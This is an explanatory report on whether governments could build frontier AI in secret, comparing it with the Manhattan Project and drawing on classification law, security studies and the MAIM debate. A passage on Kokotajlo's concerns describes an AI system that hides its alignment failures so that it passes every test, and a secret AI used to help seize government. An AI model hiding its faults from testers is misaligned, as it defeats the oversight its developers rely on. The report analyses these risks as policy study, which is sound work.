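# Whether frontier AI could be developed in secret like stealth and nuclear programs

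## What can be secret about a weapon or an AI model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies, mostly American and Chinese, build these models today and sell them to the public. As the models have become useful for hacking and intelligence analysis, people who study AI policy have asked whether a government could move this work into a secret program, as the United States did with the atomic bomb in the 1940s and with its first stealth attack aircraft, the F-117, a generation later. Opinions differ sharply, partly over facts and partly because "secret" can mean several different things. For example, everyone knows that the United States has nuclear weapons, but the designs of its current ones are still secret.

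### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or other data and returns a prediction. The prediction depends on the model weights, a file of learned numbers that typically has hundreds of billions of entries or more. Before training, these numbers are random, so the output is meaningless.

Developers need specialized chips, data and know-how to turn that noise into something useful. Analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The data include text, computer code and images, along with practice problems whose answers a program can check. The know-how is largely algorithmic insights, the techniques and design choices that improve models or make them cheaper to train. Researchers can write much of this down in papers or code. The rest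 is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and documents do not fully convey, such as a feel for why a training run is going wrong.

The training run is the long computation that produces the weights. In its first and usually largest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software scores the error, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. It then calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, and moves the weight a small step that way. The chips repeat this over trillions of tokens. Later stages use examples of good answers, and tasks that people or programs grade, to turn the model into an assistant that can hold a conversation or carry out a job.

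Engineers estimate the number of operations needed to train a model as C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is there because each weight takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the software works out the correction. Meta published the figures for Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion weights, trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens of text. The formula gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which Meta spread over up to 16,000 H100 chips.

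The resulting file is small by comparison. At two bytes per number, Llama's weights take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without training it again. Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model, meaning that Meta put the weights online for anyone to download. Developers of closed models keep the weights on servers they control and sell access, so customers see only the model's answers. A competitor can still copy some of the model's abilities by training its own model on those answers, a technique known as distillation.

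OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta build frontier AI models in the United States, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. The US government mostly deals with American developers as an outside party, and because it doesn't own their models, it has to ask for access. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days.

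### What a program may hide

The people running a weapons or AI program may try to hide its existence, size, location or methods. They may also try to hide the finished product, how well it performs, or how its owner will use it.

| What may be secret | Example from weapons | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Timber Wind, a US nuclear-rocket project that officials once could not mention | GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and announced the following March |
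| Size and sites | The number of warheads in a stockpile and where the military stores them | The number of chips in a training run and the buildings that house them |
| Methods | The process for producing bomb-grade material | The training techniques behind GPT-4, which OpenAI withheld when it released the model |
| Finished product | A stealth aircraft in a locked hangar | The file of weights |
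| Performance | The explosive yield of a warhead | How well a model can break into computer networks |
| Use | The list of targets | The tasks that an intelligence agency gives a model |

Stockpile quantities, storage locations, yields and targeting may all be secret, according to *A Classification Overview of Restricted Data (RD) and Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* (2010), a Department of Energy brochure for people who have just received a nuclear clearance. A program's very existence can also be classified. The Federation of American Scientists, which has long tracked government secrecy, gives Timber Wind as an example.

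A program can lose one of these secrets and keep the others. In the June 2026 order, the White House told several departments, including the Treasury and the Department of War, to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The government's measurements of a model's hacking ability can stay secret even when the model itself is on public sale.

The difference between methods and product also matters more for AI than for aircraft. A spy who steals a finished aircraft has one aircraft, and perhaps some clues about how to build another. A spy who copies a model's weights can make as many more copies as storage allows, but may learn little about how to train the next model. A spy who learns only the methods still needs chips, data and a training run to produce a model.

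### From whom

Governments usually keep secrets with rival states in mind. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the June 2026 order aims among other things to protect American "ingenuity and intellectual property" from theft by adversaries. But under its current rules, the US Department of Defense shares even some of its most tightly held programs with friendly governments whose forces complement its own.

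Commercial competitors want much the same technical information, but they can get it in other ways, such as hiring a rival's engineers or buying its product and studying how it behaves. A company protects itself with passwords, confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law. It may try hard to hide a training technique while heavily advertising the model's performance.

Anything the general public learns, rival states learn too, but a foreign intelligence service may know about a site or program that voters have never heard of. Governments can also leave the public unsure whether published information is accurate. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), a rule on handling nuclear secrets, bars people with access to classified information from confirming or expanding on it when it appears in open publications, because a comment could reveal that the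 information is accurate.

The remaining group from which a program might be kept secret is its own country's legislature. In the United States, Congress approves the funding and oversees the departments that spend it, so keeping a program secret from Congress requires a legal arrangement.

### The legal tools

Classification is a government's legal power to restrict information to people it has cleared and to punish disclosure. Most American classification rests on Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. An authorized official assigns one of three levels according to the harm that disclosure could do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The information must also belong to a category listed in the order. AI research would fit most easily under scientific and technological matters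 relating to national security, and a military model under weapons systems or operations.

Officials may classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. They therefore can't classify a model that a company trains with its own money for its own customers unless the government gains control of it. A contractor who produces information that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Officials may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security, or use classification to restrain competition.

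Officials may, however, classify a compilation of individually harmless facts if the collection reveals something that the separate facts do not. For a government AI project, a list of chip orders and electricity contracts might qualify. An official who cannot set an earlier release date normally marks information for release after 10 years, or up to 25 if it is sensitive enough. Exceptions include key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. A leak does not end the classification. Under the 2009 White House order, people who disclose classified information can lose their access or their jobs. *The Protection of Classified Information* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) summarizes the criminal laws that also apply to unauthorized disclosure.

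The National Academies' *A Description of the Current System* explains that a person with a security clearance must also have a "need to know" particular information before seeing it. Compartmentalization builds on this idea by splitting a project so that each person learns only what their own task requires. Managers of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, relied on it heavily. In an AI project, the engineers who keep the chips running might never see the training methods, and the researchers who design those methods might have no way to copy the finished weights.

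A special access program is a classified program that limits who may know of it more tightly than ordinary secrecy levels do. Only a few senior officials can create one, unless the president authorizes someone else. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules for access would not protect it. Under its *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), the Department of Defense limits access to the minimum number of people necessary and sorts its programs into "umbrellas", which it divides into compartments and sub-compartments.

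The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) defines three levels of secrecy for these programs. The government admits that an acknowledged program exists but keeps the details secret. It reveals the existence of an unacknowledged program only to people with access. A waived program is an unacknowledged program that the Secretary of Defense has also exempted from the normal reporting to Congress.

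Even then, some members of Congress are informed. Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees and wait 30 days before starting any special access program. When the Secretary of Defense waives the usual reports, the chair and senior minority member of each committee still receive the information. According to the Federation of American Scientists, eight members may be told about a waived program. The 2024 Department of Defense instruction also allows access for committee staff directors, one security manager per committee and the leaders of the intelligence committees.

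How firmly the notice requirement binds a president is open to dispute. President Trump objected to a similar 30-day rule in his signing statement for a 2017 spending law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022). President Bush had used similar language to object to other notification provisions.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and the 1954 Act that replaced it gave nuclear information its own legal category, "Restricted Data". It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, and on the use of that material to produce energy. Ordinary information becomes classified when an official decides it should be, but Restricted Data is "born classified", as the National Academies put it. It is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if no official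 has seen it and the government had no part in the work. According to a history of classification on the Federation of American Scientists website, no other American statute had set up a program to restrict the spread of information when the history was written.

In practice, the government has some discretion over what it treats as Restricted Data. Under a 2018 Department of Energy rule, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must determine in writing whether information that a private person produced without a government contract counts as Restricted Data. Classifiers of new information must also consider whether it is already so widely known that classifying it would damage the system's credibility. The government has tested its power over private publication in court only once, in 1979, when it won a temporary injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print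 an article on the hydrogen bomb compiled from public sources. The case left the extent of that power largely unresolved. Officials have also declassified whole areas of Restricted Data, including civil power reactors, largely to make commercial use possible.

The definition covers nuclear matters, so a new method for training AI models has no such status at birth.

### Cold War conditions and the AI industry

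The government kept the bomb and the stealth aircraft secret through ownership, classification, isolated sites and vetted workforces. Contractors did much of the work, but the government owned the results and was the only customer. AI companies own their models and earn their income by letting millions of strangers use them. Cold War officials could classify a weapon program from its first day, whereas AI developers rely mainly on trade secrecy, and some publish research or release their models' weights.

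The weapon programs used remote, fenced and guarded sites, such as Los Alamos in New Mexico and a desert airfield in Nevada. Frontier models are trained in data centers, which are large buildings full of chips. These buildings need a lot of electricity, and satellites can photograph them. Weapon scientists went through background checks and faced prosecution if they talked. By contrast, most AI researchers have no security clearance, many are citizens of other countries, and they move freely between competing firms.

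## The case that a government could build frontier AI in secret

Some people who expect AI to decide future wars think the US government will have to lock the work down, much as it did with the atomic bomb. They could mean the weak claim that a government could secure the contents of a frontier AI project, such as the model weights and algorithmic insights, or the strong claim that it could hide the project's existence from rivals. The best-known writers on this side of the debate make only the weak claim.

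### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner was a researcher at OpenAI until the company fired him in spring 2024. That June he published "Situational Awareness", a long essay on where AI was heading. Aschenbrenner (2024) thought it "strikingly plausible" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work as well as people can, would arrive by 2027. He expected superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people, by about 2030. Two chapters, *lock down the labs* and *IV. The Project*, contain his argument about secrecy, which goes roughly like this:

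1. Superintelligence will decide military conflicts, and a lead of even a few months could be enough to win one.
2. Rival states, above all China, will therefore make stealing it the top priority of their intelligence services.
3. A private company probably can't withstand that, however hard it tries.
4. A government has a much better chance, because it can vet staff, imprison people who leak, guard buildings and call on its own intelligence agencies.
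5. The US government will therefore take charge of the work and move the core researchers to a secure location.

Aschenbrenner offers this mainly as a forecast, though he also thinks it is the least bad option.

Aschenbrenner argues that model weights and algorithmic insights need protection at different times. He thinks stealing GPT-4's weights would have done China little good, but stealing a model that could do AI research by itself would eliminate any American lead, because the thief could use it to develop its successor. Algorithmic insights need protection years earlier, because researchers are already working out the methods that later models will use. He estimates that better algorithms improve efficiency by about half an order of magnitude a year, so after one year a developer needs only about a third as much computing power for the same result. At that rate, a four-year lead would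 amount to two orders of magnitude, or a 100-fold gain in efficiency. He therefore considers stolen insights more valuable to China than a much larger data center.

The evidence for the third premise is mixed. Aschenbrenner cites a US indictment of a Google engineer who allegedly took AI code by pasting it into Apple's Notes app and saving it as PDF files. This is a documented case of weak security at a company that probably has the best security in the industry. His evidence that no company could protect its weights well enough is the opinion of one unnamed expert, who thought China could probably steal them even after a private crash program to improve security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report's similar conclusion that stopping a determined state may be impossible without government help. But governments are also vulnerable to theft, and Aschenbrenner's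 own list of successful thefts includes 22 million security-clearance files taken from the US government.

He still thinks the secrets can be protected. Perhaps only dozens of people at a company need to know the details of a particular breakthrough, and security staff could vet and monitor a group of that size. He points to trading firms such as Jane Street, which keep their edge even though, he was told, an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. For AI he wants much stricter measures. All research staff would work in a SCIF (a sealed facility for handling classified information), more than one person would have to approve any code before it ran, and the data centers would have no connection to outside networks. He would apply the same rules to the data centers that run finished models, which also hold copies of the weights.

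All of this would slow research. A company that accepted a 10% slowdown on its own would fall behind its competitors, but Aschenbrenner argues that the country would be better off if every company accepted it, because a slightly smaller lead is worth more than one China can copy.

None of this requires hiding the project's existence. Aschenbrenner notes that Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and says the government probably shouldn't repeat that secrecy. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars and allied democracies to join, so the project would be common knowledge.

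Several of his predictions came with dates:

| Prediction | Expected | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people with PhDs at solving problems | 2025 or 2026 | Has happened, most clearly in mathematics |
| American companies leak key AGI breakthroughs to China | By mid-2026 | Not established |
| Washington debates a Manhattan Project for AGI | 2026 or 2027 | Started early, in November 2024 |
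| AI agents start to automate software engineering widely | 2027 or 2028 | Already under way |
| A government project is running, with its core researchers at a secure site | Late 2026 to 2028 | Has not happened |

The prediction about leaks is the hardest to judge. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood put China's frontier AI about seven months behind America's and described a state-backed campaign to steal American technology. Aschenbrenner had expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, so he would expect a gap this small if the secrets had leaked. But skilled Chinese researchers could also have kept the gap this small without leaks.

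Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government project by 2028 could still prove correct. So far the White House has asked companies for early access to their models and left the companies in charge. A classified project could in principle have already begun, but the one he described involves the leading companies merging, which would be hard to miss.

### The commission's "Manhattan Project"

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a 12-member body that Congress created in 2000, prompted an early debate in Washington. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The commissioners approved the report unanimously.

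The recommendation includes two specific measures. Congress would authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead of others. The recommendation contains nothing about classification, clearances or guarded sites.

The commissioners seem to have had the Manhattan Project's speed and funding in mind. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. Anna Tong reported that the commission stressed partnership with private companies. The recommendation supports neither the weak claim nor the strong one, though people often cite it as support for a secret AI program.

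### What Gladstone AI found

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to work out what a secure project would need. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, based it on a year of interviews with more than 100 people, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, former government hackers, AI researchers and executives, constitutional lawyers and data center builders. In November 2024 they also toured a large AI data center with former special forces operators.

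The operators quickly spotted a way to disable the site, worth about $2 billion, for $20,000 to $30,000. The published version leaves out the method. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. Sabotage matters for secrecy because a project that loses its secure building has to stop or move to a less secure one, where the weights are easier to steal.

The brothers also found weaknesses in the equipment. American data centers depend on Chinese-made electrical parts, some of which have no other supplier. Servers contain small controller chips that keep running when the server is off and have privileged access to the rest of the machine. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of these chips. Equipment can leak information even if nobody has tampered with it. The brothers watched a demonstration in which hackers worked out the structure of a small AI model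 just from the electricity its hardware used.

Interviewees said security inside the companies was no better. A former OpenAI researcher described one flaw that gave access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and another that would have let any employee copy weights out unnoticed. The researcher said both went unfixed for months. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports that OpenAI told TIME the claims "appear outdated". The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* makes a similar complaint about the advanced models that companies use internally.

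Harris and Harris go further and conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. This is hard for outsiders to check because it rests largely on the judgment of unnamed former officials. The brothers also assume that China knows all of the companies' algorithmic secrets. But they credit China's DeepSeek with three techniques that together made its training more than ten times as efficient. DeepSeek published those techniques itself, so at least some of China's progress is its own.

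The brothers think that a secure project would need:

- a new data center far from any city, since teams studying the question doubt that anyone can upgrade an existing one to the necessary standard
- components from the United States or other trusted suppliers
- intelligence agencies involved from the design stage
- a faster and more thorough clearance process, with a route for vetted foreign researchers
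- a counterintelligence team that actively disrupts rival projects

They would have the government supervise while companies did most of the technical work. Investors would earn returns from any models the project could sell safely. Building all this would take years. One security expert told them that reaching even the second-highest of RAND's five security levels for AI would take at least 18 months.

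The brothers take no position on whether the government should start such a project, according to Perrigo. They reject the strong claim. Everyone they asked, including people in the intelligence community and the Department of Energy, agreed that the project would use too much electricity to conceal. Spreading the chips across several states wouldn't solve the problem, because intelligence specialists considered the cables between the sites too easy to compromise. If the United States builds such a cluster, Harris and Harris write, "China will know about it." This is partly why they want to disrupt rival projects as well as guard the American one.

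### Sites, staff and housing

Tschirhart and Stockton (2025) looked at the same problem from the point of view of the people who would have to do the work. Their April article in the online publication AI Frontiers, *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, begins with Los Alamos, which appeared on no maps. Scientists lived there with their families in government housing, and security officers controlled their contact with the outside world.

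A secret AI project would start with heavily secured data centers modeled on SCIFs, the facilities where the US government handles classified information. Some SCIFs are underground. Armed guards control the doors, and staff leave their phones and fitness trackers outside. An AI project would probably need more protection than this, because its managers would also have to check the chips and other hardware for hidden flaws.

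Staffing would be harder. A standard government background check can take months or years, and by one measure nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China. The project would also keep monitoring staff after clearing them. The National Security Agency tightened its rules in this way after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its files in 2013, and it now requires two people to approve sensitive actions.

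Housing researchers at a remote site may be the hardest part of the Manhattan Project to copy. A physicist in 1943 had few other places to work on a bomb, but an AI researcher today can choose among many well-paid jobs. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a startup instead. Harris and Harris are more optimistic because many researchers they know see the work as a calling and would put up with a lot to take part.

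Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of how to protect weights, thinks the project could avoid most of this. He told AI Frontiers that most of the work at an AI company doesn't require direct access to the full weights, so only small groups would have to follow the strictest rules. This may well be right for weights, which managers can keep on a few guarded servers. A government that cared only about protecting them could leave most researchers in San Francisco. But algorithmic insights "resist centralization", as RAND puts it, partly because people carry them in their heads. Aschenbrenner wants every researcher in a SCIF because he wants to protect these insights as well as the weights.

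### Whether secrecy requires a takeover

The best objection to Aschenbrenner's forecast is that most technologies with military uses never had a Manhattan Project. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, which private companies make and sell to everyone. Governments keep only the last few steps secret. An enemy can buy electricity but still can't build a stealth bomber, because it lacks the designs and the engineers. If AI is a general-purpose input like electricity, the military could buy an ordinary commercial model, connect it to secret data and software, and classify only the result, with no reason to impose secrecy on the rest of the industry.

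Aschenbrenner replies that the government could work through the companies. He expects something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, possibly as a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the cloud providers. Boeing sells airliners to anyone but can sell stealth aircraft only to the government. Similarly, an AI company could build restricted models under contract and later sell civilian ones, once the most dangerous period had passed.

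This deals with the worry that the government would have to own and run a whole industry. It doesn't show that the models themselves need to be secret, which depends on how much a thief could do with the weights alone. If a model needs an army's own data and targeting software to be useful in war, stealing it would do little for a rival. But if it can do AI research or break into computer networks without much help, a rival with enough chips could start using it right away.

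## The case that rivals would find out anyway

Harris and Harris expect China to learn of any large American project, but they think a well-guarded one could still protect its contents. Other writers think discovery would defeat the purpose. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to see the project, become alarmed and perhaps sabotage it. Daniel Kokotajlo expects foreign spies to learn the main facts while the American public, most of Congress and outside scientists remain unaware of them.

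### A compound in the desert

In March 2025, four months after the congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project, "Superintelligence Strategy" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that a crash program of that kind would provoke the countries it was meant to outrun. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data.

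They argue that those countries would fear a state that alone had superintelligence, because it could develop weapons faster than anyone could counter them and might even find a way around its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Russia and China would have little reason to believe an American promise to use it peacefully, and they would also suffer if the Americans lost control of the system. Kokotajlo made a similar comparison in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, saying that governments will come to see a rival's superintelligence program much as they see a hostile neighbor's nuclear program. They may fear it more, because there are strong norms against using nuclear weapons and none yet against using superintelligence.

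Frightened governments would look for the project, and it would be hard to miss. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a desert compound visible to satellites. Hiding a site with the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips would be difficult, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), though nobody could rule it out completely. Developers also can't easily put frontier data centers underground because they are so large and give off so much heat, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics.

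Rivals could also get in through the workforce. Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at leading American AI companies. Excluding them would lose the project many of the people it needed most, but keeping them would give Chinese intelligence more people to approach. Hendrycks and colleagues, like Aschenbrenner, doubt that any AI company could keep out a superpower.

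A rival that found the project would have several ways to respond, and could move from one to the next:

1. spying on the project
2. covert sabotage, such as quietly damaging a training run
3. open cyberattacks
4. physical attacks on data centers or their power supply
5. wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper presents MAIM as a forecast of how states will behave, not a call for attacks. It recommends that governments make the standoff safer, for example by agreeing on inspections and on which kinds of AI project would be intolerable.

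On this view, secrecy makes the danger worse. Hendrycks and Khoja expect rivals to take heavy protection and a refusal to allow inspections as evidence of a bid for dominance. Security can also take away a rival's milder options. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike. Aschenbrenner wants almost exactly this kind of protection.

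Seeing a project is easier than stopping it, though. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the forecast into three claims: China expects that an American superintelligence would leave it nearly powerless (about 70% likely), China then attacks and delays American work by at least six months (about 60%), and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%). Multiplying these gives about 25%. But the last two claims are mostly about who would be willing to fight, so someone could accept the 25% and still be nearly certain that China would find the project.

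### What satellites can't photograph

A rival needs to know how capable the model is as well as where the chips are, and buildings reveal little about the model's capability. Jason Ross Arnold makes this criticism in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Chips and data centers are easy to count, but new algorithms can matter just as much. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that had needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them, even though DeepSeek wasn't a secret project.

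Arnold expects governments to both overestimate and underestimate their rivals' progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a new model design that put China far ahead. Either government could also spread false information to make its progress look slower than it was. Spies who can track a rival's progress can also steal its methods, so neither government is likely to tolerate much spying.

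Some of this applies more to today's industry than to a secret government project. Arnold worries that a dozen or more American companies, many with several sites, give foreign spies too much to watch. The merger Aschenbrenner expects would give spies one obvious place to look.

An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute compares detecting a rival's frontier AI with detecting the first Soviet atomic test. American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles from the explosion on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still doubted that the Soviets had a bomb. A new AI model leaves no such trace in the air, and even its developers may need time to realize what it can do.

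The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, thinks the difficulty of detecting AI progress undermines deterrence. Hendrycks has suggested treating an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without human researchers, as a line no state may cross. But this work would happen on computers inside a company, and the change from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them may be gradual. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often improve a model considerably after its main training. A foreign government would know even less. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to allow inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish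 something it can detect only through inspections. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which outsiders can see.

These criticisms are encouraging for advocates of secrecy. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy based on them. The United States could protect its data centers, threaten massive retaliation for any attack and make it hard for China to judge how advanced American AI is. It might also spread its computing across many sites or build underground. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a poorly coordinated standoff.

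Hendrycks and Khoja say poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, whether or not governments adopt their proposals. That is a fair defense of the proposals, but in making it they concede that rivals might not see very well. They also argue that secrecy would be hard to keep. In most projections, automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice. Security at most AI companies is lax, so a capable intelligence service can learn what is happening inside. Better security would take time and money that a company in a race can't easily spare.

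The point about lax security is strong today, but a government project would try to tighten security. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, one reader who defended the paper accepted that limited visibility would eventually become a problem. So a rival would probably know that the project existed and roughly how large it was, but could be badly wrong about the model's performance. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence. They might not believe even accurate reports from inside an American lab.

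### Who would be left in the dark

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads a forecasting group. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025, he wrote that a company probably could hide AGI from the public for a while. He guessed that companies already took three to nine months to announce a new ability after first seeing it in their models. With AGI, a company's leaders would want to wait longer, for fear of public backlash, competitors and being shut down. AI would also do much of the research, leaving fewer people who could leak the secret.

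Kokotajlo expects the company to tell the White House. If it didn't, a whistleblower could alarm the president into closing the project. A president who already knew, and who had helped keep the secret from China, would be more likely to treat the whistleblower as a traitor.

He doesn't expect the secrecy to fool the Chinese government. He cites the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from Congress more successfully than from the Soviet Union. Secrecy around an AGI project could likewise end up keeping it hidden from the people who might correct its mistakes.

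Those mistakes are his first concern. Perhaps a few dozen people would check whether the system was aligned, meaning it reliably had the goals its developers intended. An equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to act on. If the checkers proposed a redesign that would let them monitor the system's thinking, but would take several months and make the model less capable, leaders who believed they were in a race would be tempted to refuse. They would also hesitate to ask outside experts, since each one might leak.

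Kokotajlo distinguishes alignment failures that an AI system tries to hide from those it doesn't. If the system doesn't hide a failure, developers can find it in testing and fix it, much as rocket engineers learn from an explosion. A system that hides its fault may pass every test. One such failure could be catastrophic if the system is also more capable than its developers and has wide access to their computers. Kokotajlo expects at least a few such failures when AI development is hurried and mostly automated.

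More reviewers would help, though it is hard to know how much. Suppose each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of spotting a hidden fault. Thirty reviewers would find it about 3% of the time, and 10,000 would almost certainly find it. Real reviewers share blind spots, and outsiders see less than insiders, so the gain would be smaller. Small secret groups can also get things right. Some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere, and their colleagues correctly calculated that it wouldn't. Kokotajlo replies that the physicists had well-tested physics, whereas nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals a model will acquire in training.

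Kokotajlo's second concern is that if the system works perfectly, a handful of people will control something far more capable than any other institution, and few outsiders will know. They could order it to help them take over the government. He also describes a less dramatic temptation, in which leaders who had taken reckless risks might fear prosecution once the public found out and ask the AI how to avoid it. He once thought the solution was for good people to build it first, but he now thinks even they would be tempted.

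A classified government project might get more outside scrutiny than a company's secret project, because the Pentagon would have to inform at least a few members of Congress. But those legislators couldn't discuss the details in public, and most scientists still couldn't examine the system.

### Whether openness helps competitors

Kokotajlo would keep the model weights locked up, as Aschenbrenner would, but disclose what the models can do. Once a company's models reached a certain level, it would have to publish the test results of its best internal systems. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally. It would also publish its safety case, the argument for why the system isn't dangerous, and let employees criticize it in public without asking permission.

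One commenter on his post objected that published results and access to the models would help competitors a great deal. The results would show other companies which research directions work and help them raise money to follow, and access would let them distill the models. The commenter also thought the Manhattan Project was a poor comparison, because American companies don't spy on each other as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the bomb project.

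Kokotajlo had partly anticipated this. He accepts that disclosure has costs but thinks people exaggerate them, especially project leaders and White House officials, who have their own reasons to prefer secrecy. In his view, China would already know most of what a company disclosed, and a safety case does little to help anyone train a model. He used to worry that announcing progress would make rivals race harder, but he now thinks they will race about as hard as they can regardless, and that only an international agreement could slow them.

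The argument that rivals would find out anyway is stronger for China than for other American companies. If China has good spies, it would learn little from a published test score, but a smaller American company without spies might learn a lot. Another reader defended Kokotajlo by pointing out that people in the industry and their investors already know roughly what is going on, while the public has no credible source and can dismiss the rumors as hype. The same reader thought monitoring and limits on use would keep 10,000 researchers from distilling much. Even so, published results could help competitors catch up, and a company with a smaller lead may feel less able to spend time on safety. Whether openness makes AI safer therefore depends partly on whether companies would use a longer lead to be careful.

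### Where the two sides disagree

There is more agreement here than the titles suggest. Aschenbrenner, the Harris brothers, Hendrycks and Kokotajlo all expect China to know about a large American project, and none of them wants terrorists or hostile states to have the weights. Their factual disagreements come down to four points:

| Point | Advocates of a secure project | Hendrycks and colleagues, and Kokotajlo |
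|---|---|---|
| Sites | Rivals may find the data centers, but the government can protect what is inside | Rivals can find the data centers and disable them |
| People and ideas | A small, vetted group can keep the key methods secret | The workforce is too international, and foreign spies are too good |
| Ownership | The government can take charge through contracts or a joint venture with the companies | Companies in a race can't easily afford strict security, and their leaders may share the secret only with the White House |
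| Time | A lead of a few months could decide a war, so even brief secrecy is valuable | Superintelligence would take long enough for rivals to react (Hendrycks), but a few months of secrecy could be enough for a disaster at home (Kokotajlo) |

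## How the nuclear program kept some secrets and lost others

Both sides of the AI debate cite the Manhattan Project. It was one of the largest industrial projects of the war, though many people imagine it as a small group of physicists isolated in the desert. Its managers kept the secret mainly by making sure that very few workers knew what they were building.

### Half a million workers

The Manhattan Project had 125,310 employees at its peak in June 1944, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Turnover was high, and construction crews at Hanford, in Washington state, lost about 20% of their members every month. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, nearly four times the peak workforce, though this figure may count some rehired workers twice. Most of these people had left by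 then, with whatever they knew about the project.

The project cost about $2 billion, a little under 1% of what the United States spent on the war. Wellerstein, in *The Manhattan Project*, shows how little of that went to the famous laboratory at Los Alamos. The populations of the two production sites come from Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*

| Site | Task | Share of cost | Size |
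|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriching uranium | 63% | About 75,000 residents |
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium | 21% | About 50,000 residents |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and assembling the bombs | 4% | Just over 2,500 staff at the end of the war |

Several hundred smaller sites, including more than two dozen universities, did the rest of the work. Oak Ridge alone used about 1% of the country's electricity. The army could not have hidden all this construction from the neighbors, so it concentrated on hiding the purpose.

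### How Groves divided the work

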